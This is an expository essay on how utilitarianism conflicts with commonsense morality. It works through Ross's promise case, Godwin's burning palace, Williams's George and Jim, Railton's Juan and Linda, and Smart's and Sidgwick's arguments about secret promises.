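# Utilitarianism and commonsense morality: quick intuitions, slow calculation and the cases where they conflict

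## Utilitarianism, commonsense morality and two meanings of intuition

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick set it out in books published in 1789, 1863 and 1874, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Most people live by what philosophers call commonsense morality, a less systematic set of rules and permissions about keeping promises, not hurting the innocent and looking after the people close to them.

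Utilitarians and ordinary people agree about most of daily life, but they disagree in cases like one from *The Right and the Good* (1930) by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Someone has promised to do A a service worth 1,000 units of good. By breaking the promise, she could do something worth 1,001 units for B, to whom she has promised nothing. The two acts have the same effects otherwise. Breaking the promise produces more good in total, so a utilitarian has to say that she should break it. Ross thought that hardly anyone would really believe this, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

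### The parts of utilitarianism

Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore's version of the theory, which counts goods such as knowledge alongside pleasure, but his case applies equally if the units measure well-being. The verdict that the promise should be broken depends on several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter by Richard Chappell and co-authors in an online textbook, lists four.

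Consequentialism is the claim that only the value of the outcome ultimately matters, so a lie or a broken promise is not wrong in itself. Welfarism is the claim that outcomes are good or bad only through the well-being of the individuals in them. On this view, an equal distribution of income or an unspoiled forest matters only to the extent that it makes somebody's life better. Impartiality is the claim that the same amount of well-being has the same value whoever has it, even if that person is one's own child. Aggregationism is the claim that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts, which means that curing enough mild headaches would be better than saving one life. Many people find that hard to accept. The textbook replies that most of us already make such trades, since we allow cars to go fast enough to kill some people because very low speed limits would inconvenience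 so many drivers.

Nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, so utilitarians usually work with expected value. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, and *n* people whose well-being in each outcome is w₁(o), w₂(o) and so on:

Expected total well-being of *a* = Σₒ p(o | a) × [w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)]

The formula adds up everyone's well-being in each possible outcome, multiplies each total by the probability of that outcome given the act, and sums the results. It reflects all four claims, since it counts only well-being, adds the individual amounts, gives no person's amount extra weight, and has no term for the kind of act that *a* is.

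Suppose a rescuer must choose between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. If each life counts equally, the first option has an expected value of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives and the second 0.50 × 150 = 75. The utilitarian chooses the first, although it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

Judging decisions by their expected outcomes also separates good decisions from lucky ones. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a drug that cures 1% of patients and kills the rest. The patient happens to recover. The decision was appalling even though it led to the best available outcome.

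### What commonsense morality adds

Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, use "common-sense morality" to mean the moral views people typically share before doing any philosophy. As examples, they say that most people object to gratuitous cruelty, distinguish between doing something and letting it happen, and think we have special obligations to our families.

Results still matter in commonsense morality. Ross included beneficence, the duty to improve other people's condition, in his list of basic duties, and he held that someone under no special obligation ought to do whatever produces the most good. Utilitarians and defenders of commonsense morality therefore disagree about what else matters, and philosophers usually sort these other considerations into constraints, options and special obligations.

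A constraint is a rule against doing certain things even to bring about a better outcome. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing the innocent will refuse to kill one person even when that would stop other people from killing five, so she is not simply trying to minimise the number of killings. Theories built around such rules are called deontological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) says that each agent should obey the norm rather than try to maximise obedience to it.

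An option is a permission to do less than the best. Most people think that someone may spend a free Saturday fishing, or keep money that would help others more, and that anyone who gives it all away has gone beyond duty. The strictest form of utilitarianism does not allow options. Chappell and co-authors imagine that Sophie could save 1,000 people at enormous personal sacrifice but instead saves 999 at a slightly smaller sacrifice. If only the best act is right, Sophie has acted wrongly, just as she would have by saving no one. Many utilitarians now avoid that result by giving up the sharp line between right and wrong and ranking acts from better to worse.

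Special obligations are duties to particular people. On the ordinary view, a parent may save her own child even if that means failing to save two strangers' children. Ross thought the utilitarians' worst mistake was to treat other people only as possible recipients of benefits. They may also be our creditors, friends or spouses, or people we have made promises to, and he thought each of these relationships creates a duty.

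Commonsense morality generally allows exceptions to its rules. Some traditions do contain absolute prohibitions, such as the Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, which McNaughton and Rawling (2011) mention in *Deontological ethics*. But Ross said that he would certainly break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, and Everett and Kahane note that people tend to reject harming some to help others "except when the benefits are very large". Philosophers who build such exceptions into a theory, as Rawling does in *Deontology*, speak of threshold constraints, which are rules that hold until enough is at stake.

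Utilitarians object that if one may kill to prevent a million deaths but not to prevent five, the answer must change at some number in between, and any number looks arbitrary. Ross met a similar complaint by pointing out that Moore had no rule for weighing knowledge against pleasure either. That reply is fair against Moore, but less so against a utilitarian who counts only happiness. Still, a distinction can be real without a precise boundary, just as some men have beards even though no one can say how many hairs make a beard.

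### Intuition in philosophy and in psychology

Much of the dispute is about whether moral intuitions deserve trust, and the word "intuition" has two meanings. Philosophers use it to mean a judgment, whether fast or slow, that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other beliefs. Psychologists use it to mean a response that is fast and effortless, unlike deliberation, which is slow and conscious.

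Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, give a standard example of intuition in the psychologist's sense. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Ross's conviction about promises is an intuition in the philosopher's sense, but it was not a quick reaction. He denied that moral principles are obvious to us from birth. He thought people first see that particular promises ought to be kept and grasp the general principle only later, with maturity and reflection, much as they learn from matches and balls that two and two make four. He also reported that he had made a "very genuine attempt" to believe that promises bind only when keeping them does the most good, and had failed. Similarly, a judge may have thought for thirty years about her view that a defendant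 has a right to a fair trial and still not have derived it from anything more basic.

The belief that suffering is bad is also an intuition. Hardly anyone infers it from something else, and for most people it is instant. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory links rule-based moral judgments to quick emotion and utilitarian ones to deliberation, but he accepts that utilitarian reasoning must start from a few general premises of this kind.

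Confusing the two meanings of "intuition" produces bad arguments, such as this one: intuitions are quick emotional reactions; quick emotional reactions often mislead us; the belief that one may not kill one person to save five is an intuition; so that belief is probably mistaken. The first premise uses "intuition" in the psychologist's sense, but the third is obviously true only in the philosopher's sense. Repairing the argument would require evidence that a quick emotional reaction produces this belief and that the belief fades when people think harder. Without that evidence, the same argument would equally discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarianism depends on.

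Defenders of common sense are prone to the opposite mistake of concluding that nobody is in a position to criticise a gut reaction, because every moral theory rests on some intuitions. Although all reasoning has to start somewhere, some starting points are better than others.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

People also easily confuse being a utilitarian with calculating. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method a person should use to decide what to do. Utilitarians offer the greatest total well-being as the criterion, but almost all of them advise against using it as an everyday decision procedure. For example, a shopper who worked out how each brand of breakfast cereal affects world happiness would do no good and would delay other people.

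The idea that utilitarians need not constantly calculate goes back to the classical utilitarians. Bentham wrote that nobody should expect the calculation to come before "every moral judgment", and Sidgwick thought that people should often act from motives other than universal benevolence if experience showed that this would increase happiness. *Types of Utilitarianism* says that no one is known to have ever defended constant calculation. It borrows a comparison with golf from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong: physics determines where the ball lands, but good players line up their shots without solving equations. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare developed the idea into a two-level theory of moral thinking.

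So a utilitarian may want people to keep promises without thinking about it and children to grow up with a horror of killing. Such fast, stubborn moral reactions could be the right ones to cultivate on utilitarian grounds. Critics find it odd that following a theory should mean thinking in other terms. This is not a contradiction, but it has a drawback. A person with well-trained habits will sometimes keep a promise when breaking it would have done more good, and by the utilitarian criterion she then acts wrongly, though for good reasons.

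### When a principle and a judgment conflict

When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, most moral philosophers now use a method that the philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They start with the principles that seem plausible and the judgments about cases they are most confident in. Where these conflict, they revise whichever has less support, sometimes narrowing the principle and sometimes changing their mind about the case, and they continue until the whole set is coherent.

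Ross had worked in a similar way. He called the convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics" and compared them to scientific observations, which a scientist rejects only when they conflict with better ones. The weakness of the method is that two careful people can reach different conclusions. The textbook's *Introduction* to the arguments for utilitarianism concedes that there is no neutral rule for how much a case should count against a principle. It suggests that the judgment depends partly on temperament, and that people who like systems tend towards utilitarianism.

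We can respond in four ways when utilitarianism conflicts with a firm moral judgment. Ross's case of the 1,001 units can illustrate all four.

- Reject the theory. This was Ross's own course. He thought that we know promises to bind us, and that a theory which implies otherwise has failed its test.
- Deny that the conflict arises in practice. Broken promises damage trust, so the other effects of the two acts are never really equal, and a utilitarian with a sense of her own fallibility will keep her word.
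- Revise the theory. A rule utilitarian judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and a rule of keeping promises is surely among them.
- Distrust the intuition. Perhaps we feel bound in Ross's case only because a lifetime of ordinary promises has trained us to, and the feeling carries on working where the reason for it has gone.

These responses are not equally strong, and each faces a difficulty. Denying the conflict does not answer someone who, like Ross, stipulates that all the side effects are equal. Revising the theory raises the question of why anyone who cares about results should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Distrusting an intuition requires a reason that does not apply equally to the intuitions one wants to keep.

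*Objections to Utilitarianism*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a slightly different list of responses, meant for defenders of the theory. Instead of rejecting the theory, they can show that rival theories have consequences just as hard to accept, or they can "bite the bullet", which means accepting the unwelcome verdict because the arguments for the theory seem stronger than the feeling against it.

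### Where philosophers stand

Professional philosophers have not converged on one moral theory. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the latest PhilPapers survey, which ran in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could endorse more than one moral theory, and about 15% did.

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
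|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics (morality is at bottom about good character) | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

A further 18.2% gave some other answer. The question was about consequentialism, the wider family, so these figures put no number on utilitarians proper.

Bourget and Chalmers also asked about two well-known cases. In the first, 63.4% of respondents favoured turning a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, and 13.3% were against. In the second, only 22.0% favoured pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and 56.0% were against. Pushing was favoured by 382 respondents, while 532 accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, so at least 150 of those 532 did not favour pushing, the answer that a simple count of lives would give. They may not have been inconsistent, since 159 of the 532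 also endorsed another theory.

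## Whom to save from a fire: impartiality and personal ties

William Godwin, an English political philosopher and novelist, tested impartiality against family ties in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A palace is burning, and a rescuer can save only one of two people inside. One is François Fénelon, Archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Telemachus* (1699), a novel that attacked the rule of Louis XIV and, Godwin thought, improved thousands of readers. The other is a servant, who may be the rescuer's own mother. Godwin answered that the rescuer ought to save the archbishop.

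### The case for the archbishop

*William Godwin* (2020), a chapter in *Mary Wollstonecraft in Context*, recounts that the servant in the 1793 edition was a chambermaid, possibly the rescuer's wife or mother. In later editions, the servant was a valet, possibly the rescuer's brother, father or benefactor, but this change does not affect the argument.

In the revised wording, which Ethics of Suicide's *William Godwin* reprints, Godwin first defines justice as the impartial treatment of everyone in matters that affect their happiness, depending only on what the receiver is like and what the giver is able to do. He then gives two reasons for saving Fénelon rather than his valet. Someone with higher faculties is capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness", so the archbishop is worth more than the valet, much as a man is worth more than a beast. And if Fénelon lives he will write *Telemachus*,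 whose readers will lose some error or vice and go on to improve other people. Godwin adds that the valet, if given the choice, ought to die himself.

Godwin argued that a family tie does not change whom one should save. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my,'" he asked, that it should overturn the decisions of impartial truth? A father may be a fool or a liar, and being his child does not change that.

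Utilitarians don't need the reason about higher faculties. Bentham, for one, denied that some pleasures are nobler than others, and a theory that counts everyone's well-being equally doesn't need to rank archbishops and valets. The reason about the book is properly utilitarian, but it is hard to apply, because the rescuer has to know during the fire that the archbishop will write a masterpiece and that the valet has nothing comparable to contribute.

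Godwin also considered the reply that a father has earned special treatment by supporting his child. He answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, no matter which one. He argued that two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other.

Godwin's argument is bad because it assumes that every preference expresses a ranking of people's worth, which believers in special obligations deny. A son who saves his father can think that he owes him something he does not owe the archbishop, without thinking that his father is the better man. Another son can owe the same thing to his own father without contradiction.

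Even in this chapter he allowed that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first, because somebody has to look after each dependant and society as it stood had no better way of dividing the work. But he wanted readers to accept this only "with great caution", because more urgent claims would keep overriding it.

### The reaction, and what Godwin took back

The case, which the essayist Charles Lamb later called "the famous fire cause", appeared in print in 1793 but took years to become notorious. In a pamphlet of 1801, *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, Godwin recalled that for more than four years his book had met with praise and nobody had tried to refute it. The attacks began in 1797, as English opinion hardened against the French Revolution and its sympathisers. The lawyer James Mackintosh denounced the new philosophy in public lectures,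 and reviewers and novelists joined in. In April 1800 the clergyman Samuel Parr preached against "universal philanthropy" before the Lord Mayor of London. Because the outcry came so late, it is poor evidence that Godwin's conclusion strikes everyone as monstrous at first sight.

By the time Parr preached, Godwin had changed his mind about affection. He had married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft in March 1797, and she had died that September, days after giving birth to their daughter. His novel *St. Leon* (1799) praises domestic life so warmly that some readers have taken it as a tribute to her, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* also influenced him. In a note of 1800, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) quotes, he listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private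 affections" as one of three main errors in *Political Justice* and credited the *Treatise* with correcting his view.

Godwin's reply to Parr separates the motive of an act from the criterion by which we judge it, which is close to the modern distinction between a decision procedure and a criterion of rightness. A father should look after his child out of love, but his care is virtuous because it serves the general good. Godwin thought it usually does, because a parent knows the child's character and needs, has more power than anyone else to shape the child's future, and can give the child many small pleasures when there is nothing to be done for the wider world. He also thought that a man with a family would be readier to help strangers, because home life keeps his feelings active. Sydney Smith, in his *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, was glad that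 Godwin had given up the idea that general utility should be the immediate motive of our actions.

Returning to the fire, Godwin said that few people would severely blame a son who saved his father, because the feeling that moved him is the source of a thousand good acts. He added that the son must weigh the benefit of saving Fénelon against the damage to a valuable habit, and that the answer depends on how unequal the two lives are. Godwin also objected to the assumption that only a cold calculator could save Fénelon. He thought a person might do it from a passion for the welfare of millions, and that anyone who did it without such a passion would be "a monster".

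But Godwin never withdrew the original verdict. He thought his example had been too weak, because the benefits of a book are too remote to fill the imagination, and wished he had used Napoleon Bonaparte instead, on the assumption that only Bonaparte's survival could protect France from despotism and anarchy. Elsewhere in the pamphlet he called Bonaparte an "auspicious and beneficent genius". Three years later Bonaparte crowned himself emperor. Anyone who would sacrifice a parent to save a benefactor of mankind has to identify the benefactor correctly, and Godwin misjudged Bonaparte despite having followed French politics closely for a decade.

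### Does the usefulness of affection justify it?

John Stuart Mill gave this defence of ordinary life its best-known form in *Utilitarianism*. Critics had complained that it is too much to ask people always to act for the good of society. Mill replied that most good acts aim at the benefit of particular people, and that the good of the world consists of such benefits. He added that people, except for perhaps one in a thousand, rarely get the chance to help the public on a large scale, and that they need to think about the public good only when they do. The rest of the time they can attend to the few people their act affects, as long as they violate nobody else's rights.

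Mill's claim depended on the opportunities people had to help strangers, and those have grown. A clerk in Victorian London could do little for a hungry family in Bengal, whereas anyone with a bank card can now help one. Modern arguments about duties to distant strangers start from this change. Mill's reply also does not settle Godwin's case, because the fire is one of the exceptional occasions when a private person's choice has public importance.

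A broader argument is that affection does more good than constant impartiality would. Sidgwick pointed out that most people can love only a few others strongly. He thought that if people suppressed those attachments, they would feel only a "watery kindness", a phrase he took from Aristotle, for everyone else. A child needs somebody who will reliably put her first, and she would get little from a thousand adults who each gave her a thousandth of their attention. Friends confide in each other because neither expects the other to abandon them whenever that would do more good, and experiments suggest that people place less trust in those who calculate this way.

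If all of this is true, the argument fully justifies being a loving son, because the world goes better with loving sons in it, but it does not justify the son's choice to save his father from the fire. If saving Fénelon would have done more good, even after subtracting the son's grief and the harm to his character, then he acted wrongly by the utilitarian criterion. A utilitarian can add that we should not blame him, because a practice of blaming loving sons would do harm, but most people think he deserves more than to have his partiality tolerated.

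Suppose, to use Ross's numbers, that the father has 1,000 units of good life ahead of him and a stranger has 1,001, with every side effect included. Most of us would say that the son should save his father and needs no forgiveness for it, because leaving him to die for the sake of one extra unit would wrong the father in particular. On the utilitarian view, the father would have no special complaint if he were left to die, and if the son saves him, the only thing to regret is that the total is one unit lower than it could have been.

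A utilitarian may attribute this conviction to training, as she may the conviction about Ross's promise. But the usefulness of loyalty cannot show that the conviction is mistaken, because a belief can be both useful and true.

### One thought too many

The British philosopher Bernard Williams saw a problem in how the rescuer reasons. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discussed an example from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save one of two people in equal danger, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to insist that the man treat them equally, perhaps by flipping a coin, and he looked for a justification that would let the man save her. Williams replied that such a justification gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his whole reason would be that she was his wife, without the further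 thought that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife.

Fried was not a utilitarian, and Williams was attacking impartial moral theories in general. The man in the example does save his wife, so Williams objects only to his reason for saving her.

How much Williams's objection damages utilitarianism depends on when the extra thought occurs. Williams was talking about the man's full reason for acting, including what he would say about it afterwards. Any sensible utilitarian would agree that the man should not stop to review his principles while his wife is drowning, and Godwin had already said in 1801 that a man helping his child need not keep the abstract principle of utility in mind. Williams thought that deep attachments to other people show themselves in ways that cannot also express an impartial view, and that they always risk conflicting with it. He argued that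 without such attachments, a person would not have enough in his life to make him care about living, let alone about morality.

This is hard to accept in full. Suppose the man could save his wife only by letting a ferry sink with two hundred people on board. We would want him to think about the passengers, and his wife might want that too. If so, love is compatible with some readiness to think about strangers, and the disagreement is about how much.

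### George and Jim

Williams had already used two examples to attack utilitarianism by name in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a debate with the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support them, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will continue with or without him. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would advance the research faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

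Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into the square of a small town and finds twenty Indians tied up against a wall. The captain explains that his men are about to kill them, a random group of inhabitants, as a warning to people who protest against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, Pedro, one of the captain's men, will kill all twenty as planned. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

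A utilitarian will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. If Jim shot one man, nineteen others would live, and the man he shot would have died anyway. Williams was first bothered by how easily the theory yields these answers. He expected many people to doubt that the answer about George could be right at all. He thought even those who came to accept the answer about Jim might deny that it was obvious.

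Williams traced this ease to a doctrine he called negative responsibility. It holds that if an agent voluntarily refrains from an action, knowing that the outcome will be worse than if she had acted, she is responsible for that worse outcome, whether it comes about through bad weather or somebody else's decision. So if Jim refuses, he is responsible for twenty deaths. Williams objected that this ignores Pedro's role. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people on the captain's orders and for the captain's purposes, and Jim has not made him do it. On the ordinary view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

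That view does not free Jim of all responsibility. If he walks away, the families of the dead can fairly tell him that he could have prevented the killings. The most plausible claim is only that failing to stop a murder is usually less bad than committing one. Someone can believe that and still think that Jim should shoot. All twenty will die if he refuses, so shooting one leaves none of them worse off, and all of them want him to do it. George's case supports Williams better, because much less is at stake and George would have to give up a conviction about how to live.

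Williams argued that George stands to lose his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the commitments around which he has built his life, rather than his honesty. A utilitarian has to weigh George's opposition to these weapons against the family's income and the rival's enthusiasm, as one source of satisfaction among many. Williams thought it absurd to ask a man to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change the calculation, because this would make him a channel between everyone's projects and the best total outcome.

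It is fair to reply that every serious morality sometimes asks people to give up what they care about most. Nobody thinks morality should protect a dedicated racist's commitments, and if Jim acts on his, nineteen more people die. But the reply misses that utilitarianism oddly makes a person's duties depend on how badly other people will behave, with no limit on what those duties may involve. If George's rival would pursue chemical weapons keenly enough, George has a duty to make them himself, even though he opposes them.

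### Is Jim's horror just squeamishness?

Jim would feel terrible about killing a man, and a utilitarian can count his distress as a harm, though a small one compared with the loss of nineteen lives. She may also tell him that his horror is irrational, because shooting is the right thing to do. In her view, he is being squeamish, and it would be self-indulgent to let the villagers die so that he can avoid killing someone himself.

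Williams thought that this begged the question. Jim's horror may express his judgment that killing the man would be wrong, and the utilitarian can dismiss it as squeamishness only after establishing that the killing would not be wrong. The accusation gives Jim no reason to start seeing the situation as a utilitarian, and if he already sees it that way, he will have decided to shoot. Williams added that our moral feelings are part of how we grasp right and wrong. A person who learned to regard them as mere disturbances, like nausea, would lose his integrity "in the most literal way".

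He was right about the logic, but the same logic means that Jim cannot prove shooting is wrong by pointing to how he feels. People have felt sincere moral horror at interracial marriages, and they were mistaken. The argument does establish that the utilitarian has to explain why this particular feeling is unreliable without assuming that her own theory is true.

The utilitarian also needs a policy on which feelings to count. Williams imagined a small racial minority that does no harm but whose presence the prejudiced majority finds very disagreeable. If all distress counts, the calculation could favour removing the minority, provided the majority is large enough and its prejudice strong enough. The utilitarian could exclude irrational distress, including the majority's disgust, but would then need a test of rationality that the calculation does not supply.

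### Juan and Linda

Peter Railton took the worry about alienation seriously and tried to show that consequentialism could accommodate it. His paper *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) compares two devoted husbands. When a friend praises John's care for his wife, John explains that people should help where they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. His wife might understandably be hurt by this. When a friend says the same to Juan, he answers that he loves Linda, and that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost part of him. He appeals to the general good only when the friend presses him about needier people, saying that the world is better for having relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one while constantly asking who needed help most. He adds that one cannot always put family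 first.

Railton explained how Juan can be a consequentialist by using the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Railton's subjective consequentialist calculates whenever she faces a choice. Objective consequentialism supplies only the criterion, that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. His sophisticated consequentialist wants her life to meet the objective standard and will use whatever habits, feelings and ways of thinking help her do so. She usually acts from love or friendship, like anyone else, but she would try to change how she lived if she came to think her life was not morally defensible.

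Railton then described a harder case for his view. Juan and Linda live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week Linda sounds low, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. If he gave the fare to Oxfam instead, it would pay for a share of a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose Juan knows that the donation would do more good than the visit, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, his own guilt and any harm to the marriage, but he goes to see her anyway.

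Railton accepted that Juan does the wrong thing. But Juan would have sent the money only if he were less devoted to Linda, and he might then do less good over his life, perhaps because he would become more cynical and self-centred. To use invented numbers, suppose the devoted Juan produces 1,000 units of good over his life, and on five occasions visits Linda when a donation would have produced 10 units more. A less devoted Juan makes all five donations, which adds 50 units, but his cynicism reduces the good he does elsewhere by 200, so he produces 850. The devoted character is the better one to have, even though it leads Juan to knowingly act wrongly five times.

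This is a good answer to the charge that a utilitarian cannot love anyone. Juan goes because Linda is unhappy, without stopping to consider whether he should. Railton's account also partly fits George. It may be best to have some chemists who will not make weapons, even if one of them occasionally does harm by refusing. But under the theory George would still be wrong to refuse and Juan is still wrong to visit, so Williams could fairly object that it allows for their commitments without accepting that those commitments justify what they do.

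Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton does not remove the problem by moving consequentialism out of Juan's motives and into the background, where it governs whether the relationship continues. They think the conditions under which we would give up a relationship are part of what makes it the kind of relationship it is. Someone who spends time with a colleague only as long as it helps his career is not her friend, however much he enjoys her company. Juan would leave Linda if the marriage stopped serving the good, and on their view that disposition is enough to spoil the marriage, whatever his motives when he visits her.

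Railton's defenders can point out that decent people put conditions on their friendships too. Most of us would drop a friend who asked for help covering up a murder, and we would not conclude that the friendship had been false. But an ordinary friend leaves when staying would involve her in something seriously wrong, while a thorough consequentialist has reason enough to leave if some other way of living, open to her and psychologically possible, would do slightly more good. In practice the two may rarely act differently, because people cannot change their attachments at will and would do damage if they tried, but Linda might still prefer a relationship that does not depend on this.

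*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter in the online textbook on utilitarianism, also offers another reply, which it calls subsumption. On this view, concern for everyone's well-being can include direct concern for particular people, so a utilitarian who helps Linda may do it for Linda's own sake. This seems right, and it answers the suspicion that utilitarians see people only as places to put happiness. But it does not explain why Juan should care more about Linda than about a woman in the village without a well.

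### A philosophy for governments

The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed that utilitarians stop defending their theory as a guide to private life. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), he argued that the qualities that make it unattractive in a friend or husband are the ones we want in a public official. Officials ought to be impartial between citizens. They also rarely know how a decision will affect each individual and must rely mostly on averages and totals, whereas a private person knows a good deal about the few people she deals with. A minister who sent the only ambulance to her own mother would be corrupt, even if everyone agreed that she should run into a burning house to save her.

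The Australian economist John Quiggin has long supported this view, and he recently extended it in *Care ethics for people, consequentialism for governments, deontology for judges* (2026). He bases his account of private life on care ethics, which starts from the relationship between a person and someone she cares for. He calls it "quite literally, inhuman" to expect people to sacrifice family and friends whenever distant strangers would gain slightly more. He argues that governments should be impartial consequentialists when they choose policies, and that judges should apply the law even when another ruling would have a better outcome. He still puts care first, because concern for our neighbours extends to their neighbours, and so on, until it becomes impartial concern for everyone.

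Quiggin acknowledges that the boundaries are messy and that he has not worked out the derivation. He says cases like Jim's have force because we are in a direct relationship with somebody and are asked to sacrifice that person for a benefit we must take on faith. But Jim is facing all twenty prisoners, and he has no closer tie to the one he would shoot than to the nineteen he would save. It is also unclear which rule applies to George, a private individual whose job would be to help make weapons, or to a billionaire who spends more on public health than some governments do.

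Godwin asked for strict impartiality from the son in the burning palace but gave the state no authority to impose it, whereas Goodin and Quiggin want it from the state and would let the son save his father. His reason was that government corrupts people and that each person must act on his own judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that Godwin's principle of utility applies only to individuals, not to politics.

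## A promise no one else knows about: are moral rules utilitarian at heart?

Two friends are alone on a desert island, and one is dying. The dying man asks his friend, who controls his fortune, to give it to a jockey club, and the friend promises. After being rescued, the survivor decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart (1956) argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* that the survivor should give the money to the hospital.

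### What secrecy removes

Utilitarians usually keep promises because breaking one lets down the people who relied on it and damages trust. Smart expected the damage to trust to decide most cases. Neither reason applies here, because the friend is dead, the jockey club is not expecting anything, and a breach that nobody hears about cannot weaken anyone's trust in promises.

Smart found only two remaining bad effects, both on the survivor. Breaking his word will slightly weaken his habit of keeping it. He will also have to lie whenever somebody asks what his friend wanted, which will trouble him if he is normally truthful. Smart admitted that he would probably keep the promise himself, but he thought this was evidence of his habits, not of what he ought to do.

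A utilitarian might find a third harm. If well-being depends on getting what one wants, and not only on pleasant feelings, the survivor harms the friend by ignoring his wish, even though the friend will never know. But the patients' wishes count too, and there are more of them.

Suppose a note then washes ashore in a bottle and reveals the promise. Smart thought that the rest of us should condemn the survivor, although he did the right thing, because condemning him would help protect trust. Smart distinguished whether an act does good from whether praising or blaming it does good. His other example is a man who dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong by the utilitarian criterion, but we should still praise it, because we want people to save strangers and the next stranger saved might be Churchill.

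### Sidgwick's four tests

Smart took this distinction from Sidgwick, who had looked more closely than anyone at how utilitarianism relates to ordinary moral rules. Sidgwick (1907) recalled, in the seventh edition of his 1874 book *The Methods of Ethics*, that the rules he was brought up with had struck him as arbitrary and confused, and that reading Mill had been a relief. But he insisted that the commonsense morality he examined was his own as much as anyone's.

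He asked whether rules like "keep your promises" are self-evident, so that anyone who understands them can see that they are true without deriving them from something else. He set four tests:

1. The terms of the principle must be clear and precise.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. A strong feeling, or a saying we have heard many times, can easily pass for an insight. People see at a glance what is polite, for example, although only custom makes it so.
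3. It must be consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
4. Other competent people must agree. If somebody denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in her mind than in mine, I cannot remain certain.

Sidgwick thought the rule about promises had the best chance of passing. He expected everyone to accept that a promise binds only in the sense both people gave it, that the person who received it can cancel it, and that it cannot override earlier obligations. He compared these conditions to the definition of a circle, which most people could not give but recognise when they hear it.

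People stop agreeing when they consider harder cases. Does a promise bind someone who made it because of a false statement, or under threat? Does it bind after circumstances have changed, or when keeping it would harm the promiser far more than it would benefit the other person? What if the other person has died and can no longer release the promiser? Sidgwick thought that conscientious people would answer these questions differently, and that we feel sure promises must be kept only because we haven't considered such questions. People generally accept the simple rule, but it is too vague to pass the first test. Adding all the exceptions makes it precise, but then it no longer seems self-evident and people don't agree on it.

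The duty to tell the truth is less clear-cut. People disagree about whether it requires only that our words be true or also that we prevent listeners from drawing false conclusions. Most people also accept some lies, such as those told to robbers or to a patient too ill for bad news.

### "Unconsciously Utilitarian"

Sidgwick then argued that happiness explains both the rules and their exceptions. A promise loses force when circumstances change, because breaking it no longer disappoints the expectations it first created. We hesitate to enforce promises obtained by fraud, because enforcing them would encourage fraud. We lie to the patient because the truth might harm her. Sidgwick concluded that commonsense morality is "at least unconsciously Utilitarian", and he compared becoming explicitly utilitarian to moving from a craftsman's trained instinct to a method based on science. He did not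 claim that the two agree perfectly. If they did, he said, adopting utilitarianism would make no practical difference.

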